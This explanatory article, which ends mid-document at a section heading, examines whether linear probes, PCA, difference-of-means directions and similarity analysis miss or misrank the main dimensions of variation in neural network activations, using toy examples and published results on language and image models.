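# Do interpretability probes miss the main dimensions of variation in learned representations?

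## What is a probe, and when does a dimension count as dominant?

Probing is a common way to find out what information a neural network carries about its input. A network processes an input, such as a sentence or a picture, through a series of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers. An analyst collects these numbers for many inputs, labels each input with the value of some property (such as whether the sentence is true or the word is a noun), and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the numbers. If the probe does well on new inputs, the numbers carry information about the property. But the analyst has to choose the property first, and the numbers may vary mainly with something else.

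### Activations, directions and probes

An *activation* is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one input, or for one token (a word or piece of a word). An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space, and in large language models d is in the thousands. A *representation* is the pattern of activations that a set of inputs produces at a layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that the activations encode, such as the colour of a piece on a board. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses the word more strictly, for structures that also influence the model's behaviour. The looser sense is more useful here because whether a feature influences anything is often in dispute.

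A *direction* is a line through activation space along which a feature may vary. Researchers measure how far an activation lies along a direction by multiplying each of the activation's numbers by the matching number of the direction and adding up the products. Much current work assumes that many features correspond to directions. Barez and colleagues treat this assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

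A *linear probe* is this sum plus a threshold. It computes g(w·h + c), where h is the activation, w is a learned direction, c is a learned offset and g turns the result into a prediction. Training adjusts w and c to make the predictions match the *labels*, the values the analyst assigned to the inputs beforehand. In an example from *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024), a probe takes the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and returns each word's part of speech (determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun). Analysts also train nonlinear probes, but from here on "probe" alone means a linear one.

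*Principal component analysis* (PCA) needs no labels. It subtracts the average activation, finds the direction along which the activations have the greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The result is a ranked list of directions, and somebody still has to work out what, if anything, each one stands for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), which also needs no labels, is a network trained to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary.

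### Three ways to rank first

"Dominant" can mean at least three things. A feature's *variance share* is the fraction of the activations' total variance that it accounts for on a given set of inputs. Its *decodability* is how accurately a probe predicts it on held-out inputs. Its *causal effect* is how much the model's output changes when an experimenter alters the activations along its direction, for instance by deleting that component or adding more of it.

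Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, (5a, 0.5b), where a and b are independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first number has a variance of 25 and the second a variance of 0.25, so a accounts for 25/25.25, or about 99%, of the total variance and b for about 1%. PCA therefore ranks a's axis first.

A probe for b still gets every input right, since it needs only the sign of the second number. A probe for a does just as well, so the two features are equally decodable. The probe for b gives the analyst no information about a. Its weight on the first number is zero, and it would score 100% whether a took up nearly all of the variance or did not exist.

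The tie depends on the example having little or no noise. Adding random noise with a variance of 1 to both numbers lowers the best probe for b to about 69% accuracy, while the probe for a stays close to 100%. When features have the same amount of noise, those with more variance tend to be easier to decode. But when there is little noise, a feature with a tiny share of the variance can be as easy to decode as one with nearly all of it.

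A feature's causal effect depends on what the next layer does. Suppose that layer computes 0.1 times the first number plus 2 times the second, which equals 0.5a + b. Flipping a from −1 to +1 then changes the output by 1, and flipping b changes it by 2, so the feature with 1% of the variance has twice the effect. If the first weight were zero, a would still account for 99% of the variance but have no effect on the output.

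Something like this happens in real language models. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al., 2024) shrinks a model by deleting the directions with the least variance on a sample of text. In *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026) also considered how sensitive the output is to each direction. For a single direction, they minimise its variance multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. They compared the two rules by KL divergence, which measures how much the pruned model's predictions differ from the original's. At a 30% pruning rate, the KL divergence for Llama 3.2 3B was 1.58 under the variance rule and 0.94 under theirs. For Mistral 7B the gap was much smaller, 0.98 against 0.91.

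So variance is a usable guide to causal effect in some models and a rather poor one in others. But pruning tests only the lowest-variance directions. The result shows that some of these matter more than their variance suggests, but not whether the highest-variance direction also has the largest effect.

### Variance share depends on the units

Suppose we multiply the first number in the earlier activation (5a, 0.5b) by 0.1 and the second by 10, which gives (0.5a, 5b). If we also multiply the next layer's weight on the first number by 10 and its weight on the second by 0.1, the weights become 1 and 0.2, and the output is still 0.5a + b for every input. The network computes the same function, but b now has 99% of the variance.

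| Measure | a, before | b, before | a, after | b, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance share | 99% | 1% | 1% | 99% |
| Probe accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change in output when the feature flips | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Change in output per unit step along the axis | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The last row shows that a ranking by causal effect can depend on the choice of units. If an experimenter pushes activations a fixed distance along each direction, the ranking reverses when the units change, just as the variance ranking does. Moving each feature across its natural range instead gives the same ranking in both versions. Variance multiplied by squared weight also stays the same, at 0.25 for a and 1 for b.

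Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give the general form of the argument in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, for a layer whose activations X feed into weights W. For any invertible matrix A, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W leaves the product XW unchanged. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, drew the consequence for methods that look for the direction of greatest variance, writing that variance is "not an intrinsic quantity to a network's behavior". They proposed looking instead for a direction along which the examples form two tight clusters. Their method compares the variance within the clusters with the total variance along the same direction, so the scale cancels.

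In some networks, this rescaling can be done one neuron at a time. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the network's function unchanged. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes this rescaling and lists other changes that preserve the function. One of the others is to duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, which doubles the variance that the neuron's signal contributes to the layer. Another is to insert neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, which can have any amount of variance without affecting the network's output.

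### What real transformers allow

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow less freedom. Their blocks share a *residual stream*, a vector for each token that every block takes its input from and adds its output to. A normalisation step rescales this vector before each block uses it. The common variant RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which is its length times a constant.

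That division can prevent the next layer from undoing uneven stretching. It doesn't in the two-feature example, because every activation has the same length, but it does if b can also be 0. Before the rescaling, an activation has length 5 when b is 0 and 5.02 otherwise, so after division by the length the first number is a or 0.995a, which are nearly the same. After the rescaling, the lengths are 0.5 and 5.02, and the first number becomes a or about 0.1a. The next layer can multiply by 10 but not by a factor that changes with b, so no fixed set of weights restores the old output.

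*QuaRot* (2024) explains that rotating an activation does not change its length, so normalising it before or after the rotation gives the same result. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) states formally that normalisation commutes with orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections) but not with invertible matrices in general. LayerNorm, an older variant, also subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite it as RMSNorm by moving that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

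Because all layers share the stream, rotating it at only one layer requires an added correction for the mismatch with the others. *ARO* (2026) describes the symmetry as one coupled rotation of all the matrices that touch the stream. Normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which further restricts the allowed changes. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that when the gains are left in place and are distinct enough to tell the coordinates apart, the only orthogonal changes RMSNorm allows are reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. LayerNorm allows reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. In Sweeney's tests on seven models, permitted changes moved the output scores by about 0.0001 at most, whereas flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, produced a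 discrepancy of 105.8.

All of these permitted changes preserve lengths and angles, so each direction moves but keeps its share of the variance. The known exact symmetries of the residual stream therefore cannot turn a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance into one that accounts for 99%. The objection by Burns and colleagues is mathematically correct, but it is weaker for the residual stream than the toy example suggests.

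This argument applies fully inside the blocks. In the standard attention head that Barez and colleagues describe, a matrix V compresses the stream into "value" vectors and a matrix O maps their weighted average back, with nothing nonlinear between the two. Any invertible change to V that O undoes therefore leaves the head's output unchanged, so variance shares among the value vectors are as arbitrary as in the example. The same is true of activations measured just after the learned gains, since the next weight matrix can absorb any change to a gain. A claim about variance share therefore needs to specify where the analyst measured the activations.

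The scales that training produces are also not random, even where the architecture would allow any scale. Kornblith and colleagues found that image networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and they point out that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is sensitive to scale. We need experiments on training, rather than the algebra, to determine how far this makes variance a sign of what a model relies on.

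### Variance share depends on the inputs

Variance shares can change with the data even when the weights are fixed. If the analyst chooses inputs on which a is always +1, the activation is (5, 0.5b), so a has no variance and b has all of it. If a is −1 on one input in a thousand, its share is about 29% instead of 99%. In both cases, flipping a still moves the output by 1. However much the model depends on a property, its variance share is zero if it is constant across the chosen inputs and small if it is rare. Decodability has a related limitation, because a probe can't be trained on a label that takes only one value.

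Preprocessing also affects which dimensions count as dominant. Burns and colleagues used contrast pairs, which are pairs of inputs with the same wording except for one deliberate change. Each question appeared once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so the two versions differed in their last word and in whether they were true. Because they were looking for truth, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from the "No" versions, so that the last word no longer split the data into two clusters. This was sensible, but any variance ranking computed afterwards covers only the variation that remained. SliceGPT subtracts no average, so under its version of PCA the constant 5 in (5, 0.5b) would still count for 99% of the total.

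### The question in exact form

Davies and Khakzar observe that an analyst may always have failed to probe for the property that matters most in the model, and that refining the probe would not reveal the omission. Barez and colleagues say the same of supervised methods in general, which "cannot discover previously unknown features". Neither claim needs experimental support, since even a perfect probe for b does not detect a. But a network carries any number of unlabelled variables, most of them presumably minor, and missing a minor one matters little. Since a probe misses every unlabelled variable by construction, the important questions are how often such a variable ranks first, on which measure, and with what consequence.

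## How do analysts choose the axis, and what does a probe's score leave out?

Before training a probe, an analyst decides what to label, which inputs to run, where in the network to read the activations, and what geometric form to look for. Each decision limits what the probe can detect, but the probe's accuracy doesn't show these limits.

### Where the labels come from

In the first large wave of probing, which Barez and colleagues date to 2016–2019, many labels came from linguistics. Researchers tried to predict syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length from a layer's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used the 45 part-of-speech tags of the Penn Treebank, a corpus annotated by linguists. Such labels are convenient because people have already agreed on them and applied them to a lot of text. But a network that learned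 to predict words doesn't necessarily sort them the way linguists do.

In computer vision, the labels were mostly everyday words. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues combined several annotated image collections into one dataset, Broden, and compared individual units of image networks with its 1,197 visual concepts. They merged synonyms so that every concept matched an English word, and dropped any label with fewer than ten images. They warn that a unit that detects something absent from Broden will not score well, even if its meaning is clear to a person.

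A check by Bau and colleagues suggests that Broden's list of over a thousand concepts missed much of what people could describe in AlexNet, an early image network. They took units for which human raters had agreed on a description, and asked raters whether the matching Broden label fitted too. In the fifth convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the Broden labels, against 91% of the descriptions that people had written. In the first layer they accepted 37%, against 82%. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden had too few colours and textures to describe most units in that layer. The check did not cover units that people could not describe either.

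More recently, analysts have also chosen labels because of safety concerns. They want to know whether a model treats a statement as true, or what it has inferred about its user, because they hope to monitor or control behaviour that depends on these things. These labels are harder to define than parts of speech. Honesty, for example, has no standard annotated dataset comparable to a treebank, so analysts have to write or collect examples, and those examples in effect define the label.

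### Inputs, layer, token and shape

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google. They had another model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and then rewrite each question so that the opposite answer was correct. After filtering the results by hand, they had a set in which "Yes" and "No" were equally often right. Without this balance, a probe could beat chance using only the answer word.

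They then ran each question twice, once with each answer, and recorded the activations at the answer token. Recording there, instead of just before the answer, shows how the model represents answers it would not have given. They trained probes on 90% of the questions and chose the layer by how well its probe did on held-out questions and on several test prompts.

Analysts normally choose the layer where the named variable is easiest to read, which is usually sensible. But this choice may make the variable look more prominent than it is in the network as a whole. Another variable might be easiest to read ten layers earlier.

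The number of training inputs also matters. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts on 50 positive and 50 negative images each. Each image's activations contained far more numbers than there were training images, and every probe classified its whole training set perfectly, so only accuracy on new images could be informative.

Finally, an analyst who uses a linear probe assumes that the variable lies along a direction. Suppose the label for the earlier activation (5a, 0.5b) is whether a and b have the same sign. The two numbers fully determine the label, but a linear probe can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly. The analyst would at least notice the poor score, but couldn't tell from it whether the network lacked the property or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

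### From contrast pairs to a direction

A popular alternative to fitting a probe is to subtract averages. The analyst collects inputs with the property and inputs without it, records an activation for each at the same layer and token, and averages each group. The direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻,

where μ⁺ is the average activation of the positive group and μ⁻ that of the negative group. To classify a new input, the analyst projects its activation onto θ and checks whether the result is above the midpoint of the two groups' average projections. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this recipe on the activations of the last token, with 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples per concept.

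The weakness of this method is that θ includes anything that differs on average between the groups, in proportion to the size of the difference. In the earlier example, where activations are (5a, 0.5b), suppose the analyst wants the direction for b, but a equals b on 60% of the inputs. Then a averages 0.2 among the positives and −0.2 among the negatives, so the average activations are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). Their difference is (2, 1), which points mostly along the axis of a. Projecting an activation onto it gives 10a + 0.5b, which always has the sign of a, so the method classifies b correctly only 60% of the time. A fitted probe can put all its weight on the second number and score 100%.

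Contrast pairs solve this problem. If the two members of every pair have the same a and opposite b, subtracting one from the other always gives (0, 1), and so does subtracting the group averages. The subtraction gives an accurate direction for b because it cancels whatever both members share, but this also removes a, which accounts for 99% of the variance.

Another remedy is to correct for the spread within each group. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* does this with linear discriminant analysis, which replaces θ with Σ⁻¹θ, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the groups. If the second number in the unpaired example also has noise with a variance of 0.01, the within-group variances are 24 and 0.01. The weights become 2/24 and 1/0.01, or about 0.08 and 100, so the direction for b lies almost entirely along the second number. Fitted probes generally make a similar adjustment, which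 is why they can find faint features among strong ones.

Before applying the correction, that paper reduces the activations from 2,304 dimensions to their top 200 principal components. The result therefore still depends on ranking directions by variance, because a labelled feature outside those components cannot affect it. The paper uses the corrected direction only to measure accuracy. It keeps the plain difference of means for tracing how the model computes a concept, citing evidence that this direction influences the model's output more than a fitted probe's direction does.

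Analysts can also apply PCA to the pairs. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the procedure: compute the difference within each pair, subtract the average difference, and take the first principal component of what remains. The order within the pairs has to vary, because if every difference runs from negative to positive, subtracting the average removes the shared difference that the analyst wants. The resulting axis has no natural sign, so analysts need labelled examples to determine which end means "correct". The paper mentions reports that the plain difference of means often recovers directions better.

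### What four instruments respond to

Researchers also use *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (Chandrasekhar and Melnyk, 2026) describes as comparing patterns of pairwise dissimilarity. The analyst measures the distance between the activations for each pair of inputs and puts the distances in a table. A second table holds the distances for the same inputs in another network, in brain recordings, or according to a hypothesis such as "inputs with the same b are close together". The analyst then computes the correlation between the two tables.

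In the representation (5a, 0.5b), two inputs that differ only in a have a squared distance of 100, and two that differ only in b have a squared distance of 1. Over many inputs, the table of squared distances correlates at almost exactly 1 with a table that records only whether a differs. It correlates at about 0.01 with the equivalent table for b, even though a probe can decode b perfectly.

| Instrument | What the analyst supplies | What it responds to | What it misses | Result for (5a, 0.5b) |
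|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labels | Any linear difference between labels that stands out from the noise, even with very little variance | Every unlabelled variable | 100% for b; no sign of a |
| Difference of means | Labels, ideally on contrast pairs | Gaps between group averages, whatever causes them | Variables balanced across the groups | The axis of b from pairs; mostly the axis of a if a is unbalanced |
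| PCA | Nothing beforehand; names for the axes afterwards | Large variance | Faint features, which come far down the ranking | The axis of a first, with 99% of the variance |
| RSA | A second table of distances | Features that account for large distances | Faint features, and variables that no comparison table describes | Correlation of about 1 with a and 0.01 with b |

A probe therefore misses a variable that nobody labelled, even one that accounts for much of the variance, while PCA can rank a low-variance variable hundreds of components down, where analysts don't look. RSA is also more sensitive to high-variance variables, but it needs a hypothesis, as a probe does.

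Chandrasekhar and Melnyk point out that a probe's score depends on how the probe was fitted as well as on the representation. They propose "passive probes", random directions chosen before training and never adjusted. In a network learning to estimate the orientation of surfaces in photographs, a typical random direction predicted about 2.8% of the variance in the final model's errors at the start of training and 6.4% at the end. Passive probes eliminate the fitting, but the analyst still has to choose which property to compare with the readings, in this case the size of the error.

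### When a label stands in for another variable

A high score does not guarantee that the probe has found the labelled variable. Suppose the activations carry a variable z but not the label y, and z agrees with y on 90% of the inputs. The best probe for y reads z and scores 90%, both in training and on held-out inputs from the same collection. On a new set of inputs in which y and z are independent, the same probe scores 50%.

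A probe's score is harder to interpret when the activation encodes both variables. Suppose the activation is (5z, 0.5y + noise), with a noise variance of 1. As in the earlier example with noise, a probe could predict y from the second number alone with about 69% accuracy. But on inputs where z agrees with y 90% of the time, the best probe relies almost entirely on z and scores slightly over 90%. On inputs where y and z are independent, the same probe's accuracy falls to about 52%. An analyst who saw only this drop might conclude that the network doesn't represent y, even though a probe trained on the independent inputs would have reached about 69%.

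Lampinen and colleagues appear to have found a real case. Their first factuality probe separated true from false answers cleanly when nothing preceded the question. They then told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of the real answer, and added two examples. The probe now scored false answers as more factual than true ones. They suspect that the probe's direction had tracked the answer the model was expected to give. This is normally the true answer, because training encourages models to answer factually.

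The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day questions added to its training set. The new direction stayed fairly stable for general science questions during long conversations. But when they replayed a conversation about machine consciousness, the scores for questions on that topic, such as whether the model experiences qualia, still reversed. The same happened in a role play about chakras, which they included because its questions have less disputable answers. The retrained probe may still rely on a stand-in for factuality, or the model may represent factuality relative to the role it is playing, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

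*Probing the Probes* tried to measure how much probes rely on stand-ins in ResNet50, a standard image network. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues first trained an ordinary probe for a concept such as "horse". They then collected horse-free images that the probe wrongly classified as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these from other horse-free images. The second probe had never seen a horse labelled as such. On real images of the concepts, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles), compared with 0.44 for the directions of "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

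These numbers show that accuracy is weak evidence that a probe has captured the named concept, but they are less clear evidence that probes mainly use irrelevant background. The false positives came from the ordinary probe, so the two probes were bound to resemble each other somewhat. Also, an image mistaken for a horse may show a cow, which shares legs and fur with a horse. Those features are relevant to recognising a horse, even if they aren't sufficient.

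An easier check is to test each probe on the labels of other concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), binary probes on the middle layers of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, scored almost perfectly on their own concepts and at chance on all the others. This rules out the possibility that a probe was detecting one of the other tested concepts instead of its own, but it could still have been detecting something that wasn't tested.

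### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang worried that a probe with enough capacity can also score well by learning the task on its own, for instance by recognising each word and memorising its usual part of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb" without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

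Hewitt and Liang built *control tasks* to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared in the corpus. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can do well only by memorising the tag for each word. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

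The tests used ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes would have seemed equivalent from their accuracy on real parts of speech alone. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0, probably because word identity was easier to read from the first.

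*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), by Pimentel and colleagues, criticises control tasks for giving "love" a single tag everywhere, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The best strategy for such a task is memorisation, which makes it an odd benchmark for real language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), by Voita and Titov, proposes measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, which they argue removes the need to tune the probe for selectivity.

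*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the reasoning behind Hewitt and Liang's selectivity measure. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech task with random labels. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a representation cannot contain information about random labels, so any success in learning them must come from the probe.

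Researchers still use control tasks, often adapted to test a specific suspicion. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a state from a model's chain of thought would recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states did so more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from a state's position alone. One control gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. This is good evidence that position isn't the whole explanation, but the researchers had to suspect position before they could design a control for it.

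### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author preprint from October, asks how much of a probe's score the input already gives away. The measure uses R², the fraction of a target's variance that a set of predictions accounts for. Let T be the target, O some simple information about the input, and I the full input. The *floor* is the best R² that anyone could reach from O alone, and the *ceiling* is the best from I:

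floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T), and ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T).

The difference between them is the *headroom*. If a probe on the model's activations scores R²_H, the share of the headroom that it recovers is

U_H = (R²_H − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For instance, a probe score of 0.6 is only a fifth of the way from a floor of 0.5 to a ceiling of 1, but it is a perfect score when the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 0.6.

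Garg tested the idea on small transformers that learned to combine the results of simulated studies, a task for which the exact floor and ceiling are known. When the studies became noisier, and so carried less information, a probe's R² for one internal quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the share of headroom went from 78% to 82%. The model was still extracting about the same share of the available information, so the drop in R² did not show that its representation had got worse.

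Garg then revisited published probes on Llama-2, a family of language models from 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark had trained these probes to predict the coordinates of named places. Garg computed a floor by predicting the coordinates from spelling alone, using counts of two- to four-character sequences in the names. The floor was an R² of 0.61 for places around the world, presumably because spelling often indicates language and region, and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes still recovered 63–77% of the gap between these floors and a perfect score, so the claim that the models represent geography holds at this scale. It doesn't hold for New York City, where the floor was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37) and the probes had scored 0.22 on the 7B model and 0.36 on the 70B model. Borough names and numbers in the text could explain these scores.

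The demographic probes did worse. Chen and colleagues had used them to read users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only short sequences from the conversation text reached 0.92 to 0.98, and all the published scores for these reading probes fell within its confidence intervals. The conversations were role plays written to reveal the attribute, so a model had little left to infer. Garg concludes that the accuracies don't show whether the model represents the user internally. The result for Othello probes depended on how the labels described the board, and the result for truth probes depended on whether they had to transfer to new kinds of statement.

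A weak text classifier underestimates the floor, which makes the probe look better. Garg had to set the ceiling to 1 for the published language-model probes, which can only make those probes look worse. A score at the floor doesn't mean that the model lacks the variable, because a model may well store an attribute that the text states openly.

These tests don't help with a variable that nobody has named. In the stand-in example, an analyst who suspects z can include it in the simple information O. The floor is then 90%, and the probe recovers none of the headroom. An analyst who doesn't suspect z, and whose simple information predicts y only at chance, computes (90 − 50)/(100 − 50) and reports that the probe recovered 80% of the headroom. A control task with random labels unrelated to z would also score 50%, giving a selectivity of 40 points. The probe for b in (5a, 0.5b) correctly passes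 all of these tests, but they don't reveal that a exists.

### One direction, several apparent meanings

Analysts sometimes start with a neuron or another direction instead of a label. They look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and name the pattern they see. The choice of inputs still affects which pattern they find.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, shows that a neuron's activations in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, may seem to encode one simple concept when they actually encode something far more complex. Directions that combine several neurons produced the same illusion.

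Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the geometry of BERT's activation space and partly to the common text datasets, which cover only narrow slices of possible English sentences. For example, suppose an analyst examines the direction (1, 1), along which the two-feature activation (5a, 0.5b) scores 5a + 0.5b. In a dataset where a is always +1, the highest-scoring inputs are those with b = +1, so the direction seems to stand for b. In a dataset where b never varies, the same direction seems to stand for a. Testing a probe on held-out sentences from one dataset does not reveal the problem, because they come from the same slice of English.

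Checking the interpretation on both datasets would expose the illusion in this example, but for current chat models, checking several datasets may not be enough. Lampinen and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the preceding conversation, which reversed what the direction appeared to mean.

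## Does the variance a feature occupies show how much the model relies on it?

Many analyses, including PCA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), in effect treat variance as a sign of importance. The rescaling argument shows that features in some networks could occupy almost any share of the variance without changing the function the network computes, but it doesn't show which shares training produces. To find out, researchers need a network for which they know in advance what each feature is used for.

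### Two features with the same job

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built such networks by training them to report several independent features at once, each through its own output. In the basic experiment, a network with four hidden layers received 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, or (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2. Knowing any three of those four inputs doesn't help to predict it, so the network has to combine all four. The remaining inputs were noise. (The paper's appendix describes a slightly different version, with 64 inputs and four copies of the easy one, but a check with a single copy gave a similar result.)

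After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. The researchers then examined the last hidden layer, which the network maps linearly to its two outputs. The two features play the same role in this layer, since each determines one output.

To measure variance share, the researchers predicted the activations from the feature, which is the reverse of what a probe does:

R²_f = 1 − E‖φ(I) − W f(I)‖² / E‖φ(I)‖².

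Here, I is an input, f(I) is the feature's value, φ(I) is the activation minus the average activation, and W is the linear map that best predicts activations from feature values. The researchers fitted W on one set of inputs and computed R² on another. For a yes/no feature, R² is the fraction of the variance that disappears when we measure each activation from the average of its own group (yes or no) instead of the overall average. For the earlier activation (5a, 0.5b), R² is 99% for a and 1% for b.

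In the main illustration in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. Along the top two principal components, the activations clustered by the easy feature and showed no clear trace of the hard one. Most individual units responded to the easy feature. Even the units that carried information about the hard feature tended to vary more with the easy one.

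In the 2024 paper's plots, the hard feature appeared on the third principal component when there was one easy feature, and moved one component later with each easy feature added, reaching the sixth when there were four. When the researchers kept only the top two components of one network's activations, the network still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. A language model presumably computes far more than five features, so a complex feature that matters could appear on a much later component.

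The easy feature's share of the variance also didn't track how accurately the network reported it. Before any training, a probe could read this feature from the last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The variance it occupied kept growing long after the network had fully learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard feature.

### Both features affect the output

The researchers also tested whether the directions they had found causally affected the network's answers. For each feature, they took the difference between the predicted activations with the feature present and absent, then added positive and negative multiples of it to the activations for every test input. Shifting activations along the easy feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature on every input and never changed its answer about the hard one. Shifts along the hard feature's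 direction likewise flipped only the answer about the hard feature, except that extremely large shifts also disturbed the answer about the easy one.

Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push because its two values lie closer together. The easy feature occupies about ten times as much variance as the hard one, but the two are equally decodable, and they have equal causal effects if we move each across its natural range. If we instead push the same distance along each feature's direction, the hard feature has the larger effect.

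Variance still matters because it can influence which features later learners use. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the network's activations to predict a label that matched the easy and hard features equally often. When both features matched the label most of the time, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. Probes probably behave the same way, so a high-variance feature that correlates with the one an analyst is looking for would be especially likely to mislead them.

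### Where the gap comes from

The order in which the network learns the features is one cause of the gap in variance between them. The network normally learns the easy feature first, so training it on that feature alone before adding the hard one changed the gap little. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still came to occupy more variance soon after the network began to learn it.

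Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several different ways. Take XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two bits X and Y is 1. A network could compute "X or Y" and "X and Y" and subtract the second from the first. Or it could compute "X but not Y" and "Y but not X" and add them. The two methods give different activations:

| X, Y | "X or Y", "X and Y" | "X but not Y", "Y but not X" |
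|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

Either pair of numbers gives XOR exactly, and the network computes them only to obtain XOR. Yet if the four inputs are equally common, XOR accounts for only a third of the variance under the formula in both cases. The rest distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1) with the "or/and" method, and (0, 1) from (1, 0) with the other. No function, linear or otherwise, can convert one set of activations into the other, because each has identical activations for two inputs that the other distinguishes.

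To allow for this, Lampinen and colleagues gave every combination of the hard feature's inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels together explained. Any function of the hard inputs is linear in these labels, so the measure captures every intermediate step that uses only those inputs. When the network learned both features together, a large gap remained even on this measure. When it learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard inputs explained slightly more variance. So learning order and the multiple ways of computing the hard feature seem to explain the gap only in combination.

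A feature's prevalence also affects how much variance it occupies. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on two easy and two hard features, with one of each present in 50% of the inputs and the other in 10%. The networks output all four perfectly, but the rarer features accounted for less of the variance in the networks' representations. The researchers suggest that common features in effect receive more training updates, so the network learns them earlier. Some of the gap is probably arithmetic, though. A yes/no variable that is present 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09, against 0.25 for one present half the time, so the rarer feature would have a smaller share even if the network separated the two values of each feature equally widely.

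In transformers, the order of the outputs also affected how much variance each feature had. The researchers trained 128 transformers to read a string of letters and report eight of its features one after another, in an order that varied between runs. Features reported earlier generally had more variance in the final layer before the outputs. Features with more possible answers also seemed to have more variance. In transformers trained on simple English sentences, the identity of a noun accounted for much more variance near the output than whether the noun was singular or plural.

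### The gap can reverse

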